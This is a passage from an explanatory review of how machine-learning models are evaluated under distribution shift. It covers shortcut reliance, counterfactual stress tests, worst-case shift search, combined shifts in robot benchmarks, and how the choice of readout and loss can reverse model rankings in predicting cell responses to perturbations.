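A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have preferred the exposed classifier. Yet for three versions of one normal recording, all with identical brain activity, its predicted probability of an abnormality was 0.76 for one version and below 0.2 for the other two.

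Mussabayeva and colleagues then used 8,888 heart recordings from two devices. Of the recordings from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other. They measured how much further the exposed classifier's score fell than the control's when they reversed the association between device and diagnosis. The difference was 0.023 with the encoder ECGFounder and 0.060 with CLEF-Small. The device was nevertheless easier to identify from ECGFounder's output, so testing whether the device can be identified from an encoder's output does not show how much a classifier relies on that information. For a pair of devices with almost no association with diagnosis, the difference was 0.00007, which suggests that the test does not create an effect where there is none.

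The heart data are harder to interpret than the brain data because the devices also differ in when they were used and on which patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year showed a difference of 0.061, as large as CLEF-Small's. Models that appear to rely on the device may therefore be relying largely on the kind of patient it recorded.

### Generated test data

When the dataset lacks the relevant inputs, developers have to make them. The classical way is to corrupt existing images, as ImageNet-C does. This is easy, but a new scanner changes more than the brightness of an image. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) try to generate the image that the same patient would have had on another scanner.

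Stammel and colleagues train a generative model on images along with the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. Given an image, the model infers hidden variables that reproduce it when combined with those attributes. They then change the scanner attribute, keep the hidden variables and generate a new image. The hidden variables should preserve the patient's anatomy, so the new image should differ mainly in scanner-dependent features, and the original diagnosis should still apply.

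To check the method against real data, they trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner (Philips or IDC) and tested them on the other. They did the same with male and female patients. Each experiment used three network designs with three random seeds each. They matched the real shifted images to the original test images by age group and pneumonia rate. Then they compared the change in each classifier's score on the real images with the changes on generated images and under five classical corruptions at fixed strengths. In a further experiment, they trained breast density classifiers on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from three others.

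The table shows the average error in predicting the real change, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the best corruption for each row, which a developer could not have known beforehand.

| Real test images | Error with generated images | Error with best corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, Philips scanner | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Chest, IDC scanner | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Chest, male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 |
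| Chest, female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Generated images also had the lowest error in all four tests that changed scanner and sex together. In the hardest of these, female patients on the IDC scanner, the error was 0.032, compared with 0.083 for the best corruption. That cohort contained only 65 pneumonia cases, so the real change is uncertain. In the mammogram experiment, generated images usually predicted the right direction of change but underestimated its size, particularly for the Senograph 2000D.

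For chest scanners, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, against 0.30 for the strongest corruption. But predicting the right direction for each scanner is enough to produce a high correlation, because the 0.93 pools nine classifiers tested on Philips images, where scores generally fell, with nine tested on IDC images, where they generally rose.

This is easier to see with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 18 results form 153 pairs, of which 81 compare a Philips result with an IDC result. A method that ordered those 81 correctly and the other 72 at random would have an expected τ of 81/153, or 0.53. The generated images had a τ of 0.49, and the strongest corruption 0.13. The scanner experiment is therefore no evidence that generated images can show which classifier will degrade most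 on a given scanner, which someone choosing between classifiers needs to know. The other chest experiments are more encouraging. τ was 0.70 for sex and 0.83 for the combined shifts, compared with about 0.53 and 0.77 for getting only the between-group pairs right.

The comparison with corruptions is also somewhat uneven, because the generative model was trained on images from the target scanner, while the corruptions use no information about it. The method suits a hospital that has images from the new scanner but few diagnoses for them. It cannot test performance on a scanner that has not yet produced any images.

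### Searching for the worst shift

The methods described so far require the developer to specify the shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) instead specifies a range of shifts and searches for the one that reduces the model's performance most.

In their running example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Doctors test sick patients more often, so the order itself is informative, and the model may fail if testing policy changes. In one simulation, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. As log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), these rates are −1 and 1. A shift adds δ₀ to the first and δ₁ to the second, and the search looks for the highest risk among shifts of limited size:

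max R(δ) subject to √(δ₀² + δ₁²) ≤ λ

Without the bound λ, the worst case is a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would adopt it, so a high loss under that policy is no reason to reject a model. With λ = 2, the search can still reach a policy of testing about 60% of healthy patients and 40% of sick ones (δ₀ = 1.41, δ₁ = −1.41). A developer who finds that implausible can lower λ or limit the difference between δ₀ and δ₁.

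Since adding a finite amount to the log-odds never makes a probability 0 or 1, the original and shifted distributions always have overlapping support, and importance weights can estimate the risk of every shift in the range. But a search for the highest estimated risk tends to pick a shift whose estimate is high by chance. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk near the original distribution by a quadratic function of δ, using its slope and curvature at δ = 0. The approximation is quick and less noisy, but becomes less accurate as the shifts grow.

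They tried both searches on a classifier that labels computer-generated faces as male or female, varying 31 parameters that control attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Its original accuracy was 91.2%. With λ = 2, the quadratic search found shifts that lowered accuracy to 87.4% on average. The search with importance weights chose shifts with a predicted accuracy of 82.1%, but accuracy on new data from those shifts was 88.9%.

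With λ = 8, the quadratic search found shifts that lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 for λ = 2. Whether the classifier looks robust therefore depends mostly on λ, which the developer has to choose based on knowledge of what could plausibly change. The worst case also covers only the attributes the developer thought to vary.

In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) fix an unacceptable level of risk and calculate the smallest change to the data that would cause it. A larger value means a more stable model. The change may move data points, as measurement errors do, or reweight them, as a change in population does, and both count toward its size. When only reweighting is allowed, a few points near the decision boundary receive most of the weight, and when only moving is allowed, many points have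 to move a long way. Allowing both gives more moderate changes.

The penalties set for moving and reweighting data points can decide which model looks better. On census data about income, Blanchet and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, and tilted training, which emphasises cases with a high loss. Both alternatives were more stable than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when moving points had a low penalty, and tilted training did better when reweighting had a low penalty. The ranking of these two methods changed in the same way on data about health insurance and Covid-19 deaths.

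A distribution found by searching for a model's worst shift is hard to include in the aggregate risk, because the worst shift for model A is usually not the worst for model B. Testing both on A's worst shift would be unfair to A. Searching the same range of shifts for both models and reporting each one's highest risk is fairer, but that term is then a maximum over many distributions instead of an average over one fixed P_k.

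*TESTNAV* (2026) describes a search over combinations of perturbations with two competing objectives: making the failure severe and keeping the input close to the original. The search produces a range of trade-offs between the two instead of using a single bound, and a person still has to decide which of the resulting inputs are realistic.

### When shifts occur together

If the food-delivery company opens in its second city in January, it will face ice and steep streets at once. Its tests for January in the first city and summer in the second do not cover that combination. The table repeats the invented errors given earlier for each shift alone, in minutes, and adds figures for no shift and for both shifts together.

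| Test distribution | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, first city | 3 | 4 |
| January, first city | 5 | 6 |
| Summer, second city | 4 | 5 |
| January, second city | 12 | 7 |
| Equal weights, single shifts only | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The company would choose model A on the single shifts and regret it in January. The interaction measures what the single shifts miss:

Interaction = R(both) − R(January) − R(second city) + R(neither)

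It is 12 − 5 − 4 + 3 = 6 minutes for model A and 7 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 0 for model B. Model A is ahead on both single shifts, so it wins however they are weighted. To capture the effect of the combination, the company has to add it as a separate test distribution. Model B then wins if the combination gets more than a sixth of the total weight and the single shifts split the rest equally.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as axes are added. Even with one severity per axis, four axes have 11 combinations of two or more, and six have 57. Developers will usually have to pick the combinations they expect to meet.

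Tests on robots suggest that interactions between shifts can be very large. In one test in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), five models that control a simulated robot arm succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts under one shift and 87% to 99% under another. Under both shifts together, they succeeded in 9% to 13%. If the two shifts had caused failures independently, the models would have succeeded in 63% to 87% of attempts, the product of their two separate success rates.

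The collapse may, however, reflect the tasks more than the models. The benchmark has eight test tasks. All five models succeeded in roughly one attempt in eight, and did so again in two further combinations. The same rate would appear if the combinations had made seven of the tasks impossible.

A combined shift can also change which cases fail without changing the average much. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) gave six robot models the same 400 starting situations under six shifts, separately and then all together. They counted emergent failures, in which a model succeeds under every shift alone but fails under all six together, and compensated successes, in which it fails under at least one shift alone but succeeds under the combination. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, emergent failures made up 13.5% of the situations and compensated successes 13.75%. The outcome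 therefore changed in more than a quarter of the situations, with a net difference of only 0.25 percentage points.

The largest share of changed outcomes, 34.5%, belongs to a model that acts partly at random, so some of those changes would probably occur if it repeated the same test. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the evaluation and found similar rates, which shows that the rates are stable, but the combination of shifts may not have caused every change. OpenVLA-OFT's result is stronger evidence because it is not among the models that act partly at random. The only combination tested was all six shifts, so the experiment cannot show which pairs are responsible.

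The broadest study of combined shifts points to a milder pattern. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data, with more than 100,000 models in total. They created most of the shifts by choosing which images to train on. For example, where the task is to name a shape, they used three kinds of shift:

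- Spurious correlation: nearly all squares in the training data are red and nearly all hearts are blue.
- Low data drift: the training data contain few red shapes.
- Unseen data shift: the training data contain no blue shapes.

In the test data, all colours are equally common, as are all shapes, and colour is unrelated to shape. Jeon and colleagues combined shifts by applying different shifts to different attributes, such as a spurious correlation in the shape's colour and an unseen value in the background.

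On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts rose. But spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts combined, and adding a second shift to it made almost no difference. The risk under such a combination is close to the risk under its hardest shift alone. If the risk is 0.10 without a shift, 0.15 under a mild one, 0.40 under a severe one and still 0.40 under both, the interaction is −0.05. Interactions can therefore be negative as well as positive, and a developer who assumed that harms add up would sometimes be too pessimistic. The comparison by number of shifts mainly uses two image datasets, because the others had too few images to keep the training sets equal in size.

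### Whether gains carry over

Jeon and colleagues also found that an algorithm that improves accuracy under one shift tends to improve it under others, including shifts it was not designed for. If this held generally, developers could test models along fewer axes of shift. Earlier work gives reasons to doubt that it does. As Jeon and colleagues recount, Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that robustness to synthetic shifts does not guarantee robustness to natural ones, and Wiles and colleagues found in 2022 that the best method varies with the dataset and the shift.

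Jeon and colleagues' averages show a similar limit. For networks trained from scratch, randomly varying the training images, for instance in colour or orientation, raised accuracy on the constructed shifts from 62% to 70%. On three datasets with natural shifts, including Camelyon17, these networks averaged 51% with the variation and 54% without it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did benefit on those three datasets, averaging 68% with the variation and 62% without it.

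Rankings also changed in more recent work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, combined published benchmark results with experiments in small grid worlds. The ranking of methods depended on which part of the interaction had changed, such as the starting state or how the environment responds to actions, and no method was best throughout.

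These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Jeon and colleagues mostly compare each algorithm with a plain baseline, while Wibowo and colleagues compare methods with one another. Both patterns appear in the income data of Blanchet and colleagues, where two robust methods beat ordinary training, but which of the two did better depended on the shift. A gain on one axis is thus some reason to expect a gain over the baseline elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to prefer one robust model to another. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the robot model MolmoAct2 succeeded in 71% of attempts on average across shifts that were in place from the start, compared with 61% for X-VLA. But on the one such shift that concerned how the robot carries out its actions, MolmoAct2 never succeeded, while X-VLA succeeded in 72% of attempts.

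## Readouts and how they can reverse a ranking

The robot models swapped ranks because the test conditions changed. Two models can also swap ranks on the same test cases if the developer scores a different quantity. The readout φ in the aggregate risk determines that quantity for both predictions and observations.

### Examples of readouts

A virtual cell may predict the activity of thousands of genes, but laboratories usually have narrower questions. They might want to know which gene to switch off so that leukaemia cells burn less sugar. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) uses a readout suited to such questions. It relies on gene set enrichment analysis, which sorts all genes by how much they changed and scores a pathway (a group of genes that work together) by whether its genes gather at the top or the bottom of the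 list. For each genetic change, the researchers scored 50 pathways using the measured response, then again using the predicted one. For each pathway, they then checked whether a model ranked the genetic changes correctly. For a few pathways, including DNA repair, the predicted and measured rankings were negatively correlated for every method.

A readout can also describe a cell's neighbourhood. Suppose a model puts separated cells back into a tissue, and a doctor wants to know whether immune cells have reached the tumour. A suitable φ would give the share of immune cells within a short distance of each tumour cell. Slightly misplacing a cell would then hardly affect the loss.

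Weather forecasters have long had this problem, which they call the double penalty, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on one village and a forecast puts it on the next. The squared error is 100 in each village, or 200 in total. A forecast of no rain anywhere has a total squared error of 100. The operator of a dam downstream would still want the first forecast, because if φ is the total rainfall in the valley, the first has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 100.

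For a diagnosis, φ turns a number into a category. Suppose a patient counts as infected if a blood marker is above 0.9, and the true level is 1.0. Model A predicts 0.8 and model B predicts 1.5. Model A is closer to the true level, but only model B gives the right diagnosis.

If a model predicts a distribution of possible marker levels, φ turns the prediction into a probability, say 80%, that the level is above the same threshold of 0.9, and turns the observation into 1 or 0. The squared difference, called the Brier score, is 0.04 if the patient is infected and 0.64 if not.

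Hu and Chen also list calibration as a readout. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 80% turn out to be infected. This can only be checked on a group of patients, so calibration needs a separate calculation and does not quite fit a formula that averages a loss over individual cases. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* measures calibration in the units that clinical laboratories use. These laboratories add up points of evidence for and against a genetic variant causing disease, so the researchers measured how far the points assigned to a computer prediction were from the points it should have received.

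### Separating the readout from the loss

After fixing the readout, the developer still has to choose a loss. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* uses two measures to compare predictions with observations for the 1,000 most active genes in untreated cells. The first is the distance between them. The second is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes, which is unaffected if all the predicted changes are too small or too large by the same factor.

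Distance and correlation can rank models differently. Suppose three genes change by 2, 1 and −1. One model predicts 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and another predicts 2, 1 and 0. The second has the smaller distance (1.00 against 1.22), but the first has the higher correlation (1.00 against 0.98). Changing only the loss reverses the ranking, even though the readout stays the same, so anyone reporting a reversal should say whether they changed the readout or the loss.

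Such reversals cannot put a perfect model behind another in expected loss if the loss is proper. A loss for probability forecasts is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. Pic and colleagues prove that a proper loss remains proper when the same readout is applied to forecast and observation. But most useful readouts discard information, so some wrong forecasts do as well as the perfect one. For example, the total rainfall in the valley is the same whichever village gets the rain. The order of two imperfect models can still be reversed under a proper loss, and developers usually have to compare imperfect models.

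### A worked example with 105 genes

Suppose a laboratory measures 105 genes after giving cells a drug. Five genes change by 2 and the other 100 do not change. Model A predicts no change in any gene. Model B predicts the five changes exactly but is wrong by 0.5 on each of the other genes.

Model A's squared errors add up to 5 × 2² = 20, and model B's to 100 × 0.5² = 25. Dividing by the number of genes scored gives the mean squared errors:

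| Genes scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 0.190 | 0.238 |
| The 5 that respond | 4 | 0 |
| The 100 that do not respond | 0 | 0.25 |

Model A scores better across all genes, even though its prediction doesn't depend on the drug. Model B scores better on the genes that the drug affects, so it is clearly more useful if the laboratory wants to know what the drug does.

The result over all genes is also fragile. If the laboratory had measured only 75 of the unresponsive genes, model B's squared errors would have added up to 18.75 and it would have won. The number of unresponsive genes in a dataset often depends on how someone filtered the data, which has nothing to do with the quality of the models.

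A developer can also keep all the genes and weight them. If the responding genes together get a share w of the weight, the loss is 4w for model A and 0.25(1 − w) for model B. Model B has the lower loss if w is more than 1/17, or about 5.9%. The plain average gives the responding genes 5/105 of the weight, or about 4.8%, so model A has the lower loss there.

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, call this problem signal dilution and propose such a weighted error:

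WMSE = Σ_i w_i (μ_i − μ̂_i)²

Here μ_i is the average observed activity of gene i after a given perturbation, and μ̂_i is the prediction. The weight w_i increases with how clearly the gene's activity differs from its activity under all other perturbations, and the weights sum to one. To test the measure, Mejia and colleagues took an uninformative prediction, the average of all perturbed cells, and corrected its values for the 25 most affected of 8,192 genes. The weighted error was significantly more sensitive to this correction than the unweighted error.

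Knowing the size of the error on each gene is still not enough to rank the models under every readout. Suppose a pathway contains four of the responding genes and 36 of the others, and the readout φ is the average change across the pathway. The true value is 0.2. Model A predicts 0, an error of 0.2. If all of model B's errors are upwards, it predicts 0.65, an error of 0.45. If half are upwards and half downwards, they cancel and model B predicts exactly 0.2. Model B's mean squared error over the genes is the same in both cases.

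### Rankings that no linear readout can reverse

When the loss is squared error and the readout is linear, there is an exact condition for a ranking to hold for every such readout. A linear readout φ(y) = Wy computes one or more weighted sums of the predicted quantities, and each row of W holds the weights for one sum. For the average change across the pathway, W has a single row, with 1/40 for each gene in the pathway and 0 for the rest.

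Let e be the vector of a model's errors, prediction minus observation. The loss is then the squared length of We, and the risk is its expected value:

‖We‖² = eᵀWᵀWe = tr(WᵀW eeᵀ)

Risk = tr(WᵀW S), where S = E[eeᵀ]

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S is the second-moment matrix of the errors. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared error for one gene. Each other entry is the average product of the errors on two genes, which is positive if the model tends to be wrong in the same direction on both. The risk depends on the model only through S.

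Model A is at least as good as model B under every linear readout exactly when S_B − S_A is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀ(S_B − S_A)u ≥ 0 for every vector u. Model A's mean squared error is then no larger than model B's for any weighted sum of the genes, including sums with negative weights.

The proof is short. Write D for S_B − S_A and w_i for the rows of W, written as column vectors. Then:

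Risk of B − risk of A = tr(WᵀW D) = Σ_i w_iᵀ D w_i

If D is positive semidefinite, no term in this sum is negative, so model A is at least as good as model B. Otherwise, some vector u makes uᵀDu negative, and model B is better under a readout whose only row is u.

Winning on every single quantity is therefore not enough. Suppose two models forecast a country's economic output in two successive quarters. Model A is too high by 2 both times. Model B is too high by 1 and then too low by 1. The squared errors are:

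| Readout | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the first quarter | 4 | 1 |
| Output in the second quarter | 4 | 1 |
| Total output | 16 | 0 |
| Growth between the quarters | 0 | 4 |

Model B is better on both quarters and on their total, but model A is better on growth because its two errors cancel. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, warned economists that one method can be more accurate than another on levels but less accurate on differences. *The Raise Regression* (2021) traces the use of the matrix condition for comparing statistical estimators to earlier work by Theobald in 1974 and Farebrother in 1976.

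For the 105 genes, D has one eigenvalue of 25, one of −20 and 103 of zero. Each eigenvalue is the amount by which model B's squared error exceeds model A's for one combination of genes. The eigenvalues sum to 5, so model A has the lower total squared error, but model B has the lower squared error on some readouts because one eigenvalue is negative.

In theory, some methods do at least as well as the raw measurements under every linear readout. *Adapting to general quadratic loss via singular value shrinkage* (Matsuda, 2022) discusses one of these, the Efron–Morris estimator, which pulls a table of noisy measurements towards zero by an amount that depends on patterns in the data. Its expected squared error is at most that of the raw measurements for every linear combination of the columns. In a table with 100 rows and 5 columns, noise of variance 1 and true values of zero, its expected squared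 error for a single column is 6, compared with 100 for the raw measurements.

For models of cells, test data will almost never satisfy the condition over all genes. With 100 test drugs and 5,000 genes, there are at least 4,900 independent combinations of genes on which model B made no error for any drug. To satisfy the condition, model A would also have to make no error on any of them. A more practical approach is to choose a short list of quantities that someone might use, such as ten pathway scores, and compare the two models' 10 × 10 error matrices. If their difference is positive semidefinite, no linear combination of the ten scores reverses the ranking on those test data.

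The condition also assumes that the readout is linear and the same for every case. In the infection example, model A has the smaller squared error but still gives the wrong diagnosis, because a threshold is not linear. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) scores the 20 genes with the largest observed change, so W differs between perturbations. To guarantee the ranking under such readouts, the condition would have to hold for each perturbation separately.

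Clements and Hendry instead proposed a measure that many linear transformations leave unchanged. It is based on the determinant of the second-moment matrix of the errors, stacked across all forecast horizons (Hendry, *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, 2008). But a stable ranking can be wrong for a particular decision. Suppose model A has mean squared errors of 1 and 9 on two variables, model B has 4 and 4, and the errors are unrelated. The determinants are 9 and 16, so model A ranks higher, yet model B is better for anyone who needs only the second variable. Hendry calls invariance useful but "not compelling". A published reply, *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objects that the proposal ignores other important criteria.

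### What makes a good readout

Few rankings hold under every readout, so developers need good reasons for the readout they choose. Most importantly, it should reflect the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* recommends choosing metrics by the intended application, which is easy to get wrong.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find which perturbations affect a certain gene. It tests ten perturbations on two genes, one of which responds to nine of them and the other to only one. A model that always predicts a response for the first gene and never for the second is right in 18 of 20 cases, but it is useless to the laboratory because it makes the same prediction for all ten perturbations of a gene. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) therefore calculates a score for each gene separately and averages the scores, so a model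 scores well only if it distinguishes the perturbations that affect a given gene from those that don't.

A good readout should also separate a very good predictor from an uninformative one. For the very good predictor, Mejia and colleagues use what they call a technical duplicate. They randomly split the cells that received a perturbation into two halves and use one half to predict the other. This is like repeating the experiment, and a model could hardly be expected to do much better. The uninformative predictor is again the average of all perturbed cells. On one of their two datasets, the duplicate had the highest unweighted squared error of all the predictors, higher even than that of the untreated cells.

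As a hypothetical example, suppose random noise gives each half's average a variance of 0.02 per gene, and a perturbation changes 25 of 8,192 genes by 1. The duplicate's expected squared error is 0.04, because both halves are noisy. The average of all perturbed cells has almost no noise of its own, so its error is 0.02 plus 25/8,192 for the missed changes, or about 0.023. This average has the lower error over all genes, but on the 25 genes that change, its error is 1.02 while the duplicate's is still 0.04.

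*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* extends this check to 13 metrics and 14 datasets. Weighted and rank-based metrics consistently separated good predictors from uninformative ones, while plain squared error often separated them poorly. The check needs only the experimental data, so a developer can run it before testing any model.

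The readout also has to be measurable without too much noise. Comparing the two halves of the cells helps check this, because if the readout differs greatly between them, no model can predict it well. For a weak perturbation of the gene MRPL23, Mejia and colleagues found almost no correlation between the halves across all genes but a strong one across the five genes that truly responded, so the narrow readout was more reliable in that case.

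Sometimes the readout most relevant to a decision is also a noisy one. Survival is what matters most to a cancer patient, but if only 8 of 200 patients in a test set die within a year, a comparison based on deaths depends on those 8. Tumour size is available for all 200, but it is only a proxy. Hu and Chen warn about such proxies and call the problem "metric–goal mismatch". For example, a model may predict gene activity well across a tissue slide without helping with diagnosis or prognosis.

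Developers should choose the readout before they see the results. Suppose a developer's model and a rival are equally good, and the developer tries ten independent readouts, each equally likely to favour either model. The developer's model has a 99.9% chance of winning on at least one. Real readouts are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but developers still have ample opportunity to pick a flattering one. In drug-response prediction, *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that changing the metric reversed almost the entire ranking.

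Even small details of a readout need to be specified in advance. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026), the order of the models changed with the number of responding genes scored. After correction for multiple comparisons, the change was systematic for only one metric, precision, but a developer with a single dataset would not know whether the ranking on it was stable. A full specification therefore includes the rule for selecting genes, the number of genes, the reference for measuring changes, and the loss. The Virtual Cell Challenge, a recurring public contest, specifies its evaluation procedure in advance, so competitors do not make these choices themselves.

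### Errors that a narrow readout hides

A readout that suits one decision may hide errors that matter for a later one. On the five responding genes, model B has a perfect score despite its 100 other errors. A third model that also predicted a change of 10 in an unaffected gene would have the same perfect score. If a change in that gene indicates liver damage, a laboratory using the model might wrongly reject a safe drug. Mejia and colleagues also point out that when a perturbation affects no genes, a readout limited to responding genes has nothing to score, so it cannot penalise a model for predicting an effect.

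Weighting reduces the problem because every gene still counts a little. With 90% of the weight on the five responding genes and 10% on the rest, the losses are 3.6 for model A, 0.025 for model B and 0.1 for the third model (if it is right about all the other genes). The invented change now counts against the third model, though its loss is still far below model A's. If the laboratory cares a lot about false signs of liver damage, it would do better to score the relevant genes separately.

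The usual reply to this objection is to report several readouts. Pic and colleagues recommend a set of simple ones, each aimed at a known aspect of the forecast, so that one can detect errors another misses. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 metrics. For single-gene perturbations not seen in training, the correlation between predicted and observed gene activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets and differed little between models. It tended to be higher when the perturbation had a weaker effect, whereas scores for predicted changes from untreated cells were better when the effect was stronger. Li and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different biological signals, so dropping one can lose information.

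Using several readouts again gives researchers some freedom to pick a favourable result. They can largely avoid this by naming one main readout in advance and reporting the others beside it. For the 105 genes, a laboratory looking for active drugs could choose the error on responding genes as its main readout and also report the error on the rest. Readers would see that model A has an error of 4 on the responding genes and 0 on the rest, while model B has 0 and 0.25, and could judge whether model B's false changes are acceptable.

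A model that scores best on every reported readout may still score worse than another on a new readout that combines them, as model B did on growth after scoring best on both quarters. Developers cannot anticipate every such use, but they can publish the predictions along with the scores. Someone with a different decision to make can then apply their own φ to the same test cases without rerunning the models.

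## How the readout changed rankings in cell-response prediction

Hu and Chen write that readouts tied to a decision can reorder model rankings. They cite seven studies, including a clinical benchmark of pathology models by Campanella and colleagues (2025) and a comparison by Wang and colleagues (2025) of methods that predict gene activity from tissue images, but they don't name any models whose order changed. Evidence for the claim comes instead from research on how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, where several groups have scored the same models in more than one way. Much of this work grew out of a dispute about whether deep networks predict these responses any better than a simple average does.

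### Deep networks against simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep networks with very simple baselines in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (August 2025; preprint 2024). Five of the networks were foundation models, already trained on measurements from a very large number of cells.

One task was to predict what happens when researchers switch on two genes at once in leukaemia cells. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and the test used the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random divisions of the data. Their additive baseline adds up the two single effects:

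ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are a gene's average activity after researchers switch on only A or only B, and y_0 is its activity in untreated cells. If these are 5, 4 and 3, the baseline predicts 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error than it did across the 1,000 most active genes.

Another test was whether the networks could detect interactions, in which the combined effect of two treatments differs from the sum of their separate effects. None of the networks did this better than a baseline that always predicts the activity of untreated cells. That baseline can detect some interactions because its prediction is far from the sum whenever both separate effects are large and in the same direction.

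In a second task, the networks had to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the average of all training perturbations for every new one. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used a linear model that describes each gene and each perturbation by a short list of numbers. No network consistently beat either baseline. The best predictions came from the linear model when it took its descriptions of the perturbations from experiments on another type of cell.

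Other groups reached similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep networks. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) tested three established methods on ten datasets and found that simple averages performed about as well.

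Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also noticed that, for most genes, the predictions of three foundation models did not vary between perturbations. This is mode collapse, in which a network produces much the same output whatever the input. Such a network is useless for choosing between perturbations, but it will score well on any metric on which predicting the average scores well.

### Why an average can score so well

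Mejia and colleagues found two causes of the average's success. One is signal dilution, the problem in the example with 105 genes. The other is the use of untreated cells as the reference.

Researchers often subtract the activity in untreated cells from both the prediction and the observation, then correlate the two sets of changes. But some of the change may be common to all perturbations. In this invented example, each column is a gene:

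| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change shared by all perturbations | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Change specific to this perturbation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total change from untreated cells | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The baseline, which is the average of all perturbed cells, predicts the first row. This prediction has a correlation of 0.98 with the total change, although it contains no information about this particular perturbation. If researchers instead measure changes from that average, the observed change is the second row and the baseline predicts zero for every gene.

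To test this explanation, Mejia and colleagues artificially moved the untreated reference in two real datasets, from the average of all perturbed cells to a point twice as far from it as the real untreated cells are. The average scored better as the reference moved further away, with correlations between distance and score of 0.63 and 0.58. Viñas Torné and colleagues also found that shared changes affect existing scores, and they too measure changes from the perturbed average.

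Mejia and colleagues use this reference to set the weights in their weighted error, WMSE. For each perturbation, they calculate the weights in four steps:

1. They give each gene a t-score, which compares its activity after this perturbation with its activity after all the others, relative to the noise.
2. They drop the signs and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. They square the results.
4. They divide by the total, so that the weights sum to one.

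For example, t-scores of 10, 5, −1 and 0 become 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 after the second step. The final weights are about 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 and 0. A gene with half the highest t-score gets a quarter of the highest weight.

They also propose a weighted version of R², a common measure of fit:

R²_w = 1 − Σ_i w_i (Δ_i − Δ̂_i)² / Σ_i w_i (Δ_i − Δ̄_w)²

Here Δ_i is the observed change in gene i from the average of all perturbed cells, Δ̂_i is the predicted change, and Δ̄_w is the weighted mean of the observed changes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average of all perturbed cells never scores above 0. With equal weights, predicting that average scores 0 in the example with four genes. A model that predicts the second row at half its true size scores 0.75, while a plain correlation would give it a perfect 1.

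Mejia and colleagues checked these metrics with the technical duplicate, their stand-in for a very good predictor, and with two averages, one of all perturbed cells and one of untreated cells. Unlike the unweighted metrics, the weighted ones ranked the three in the expected order, with the duplicate first and the untreated average last.

### How much the new metrics changed

Mejia and colleagues then retrained GEARS, a deep network that uses known relationships between genes, with WMSE as its training loss. On pairs of genes, its median R²_w rose from −0.068 with ordinary squared error to 0.555. Some improvement was to be expected because the training loss and the score used the same kind of weights, but an unweighted correlation on the genes specific to each perturbation also improved. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports gains from this kind of training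 on independent metrics and for several families of methods.

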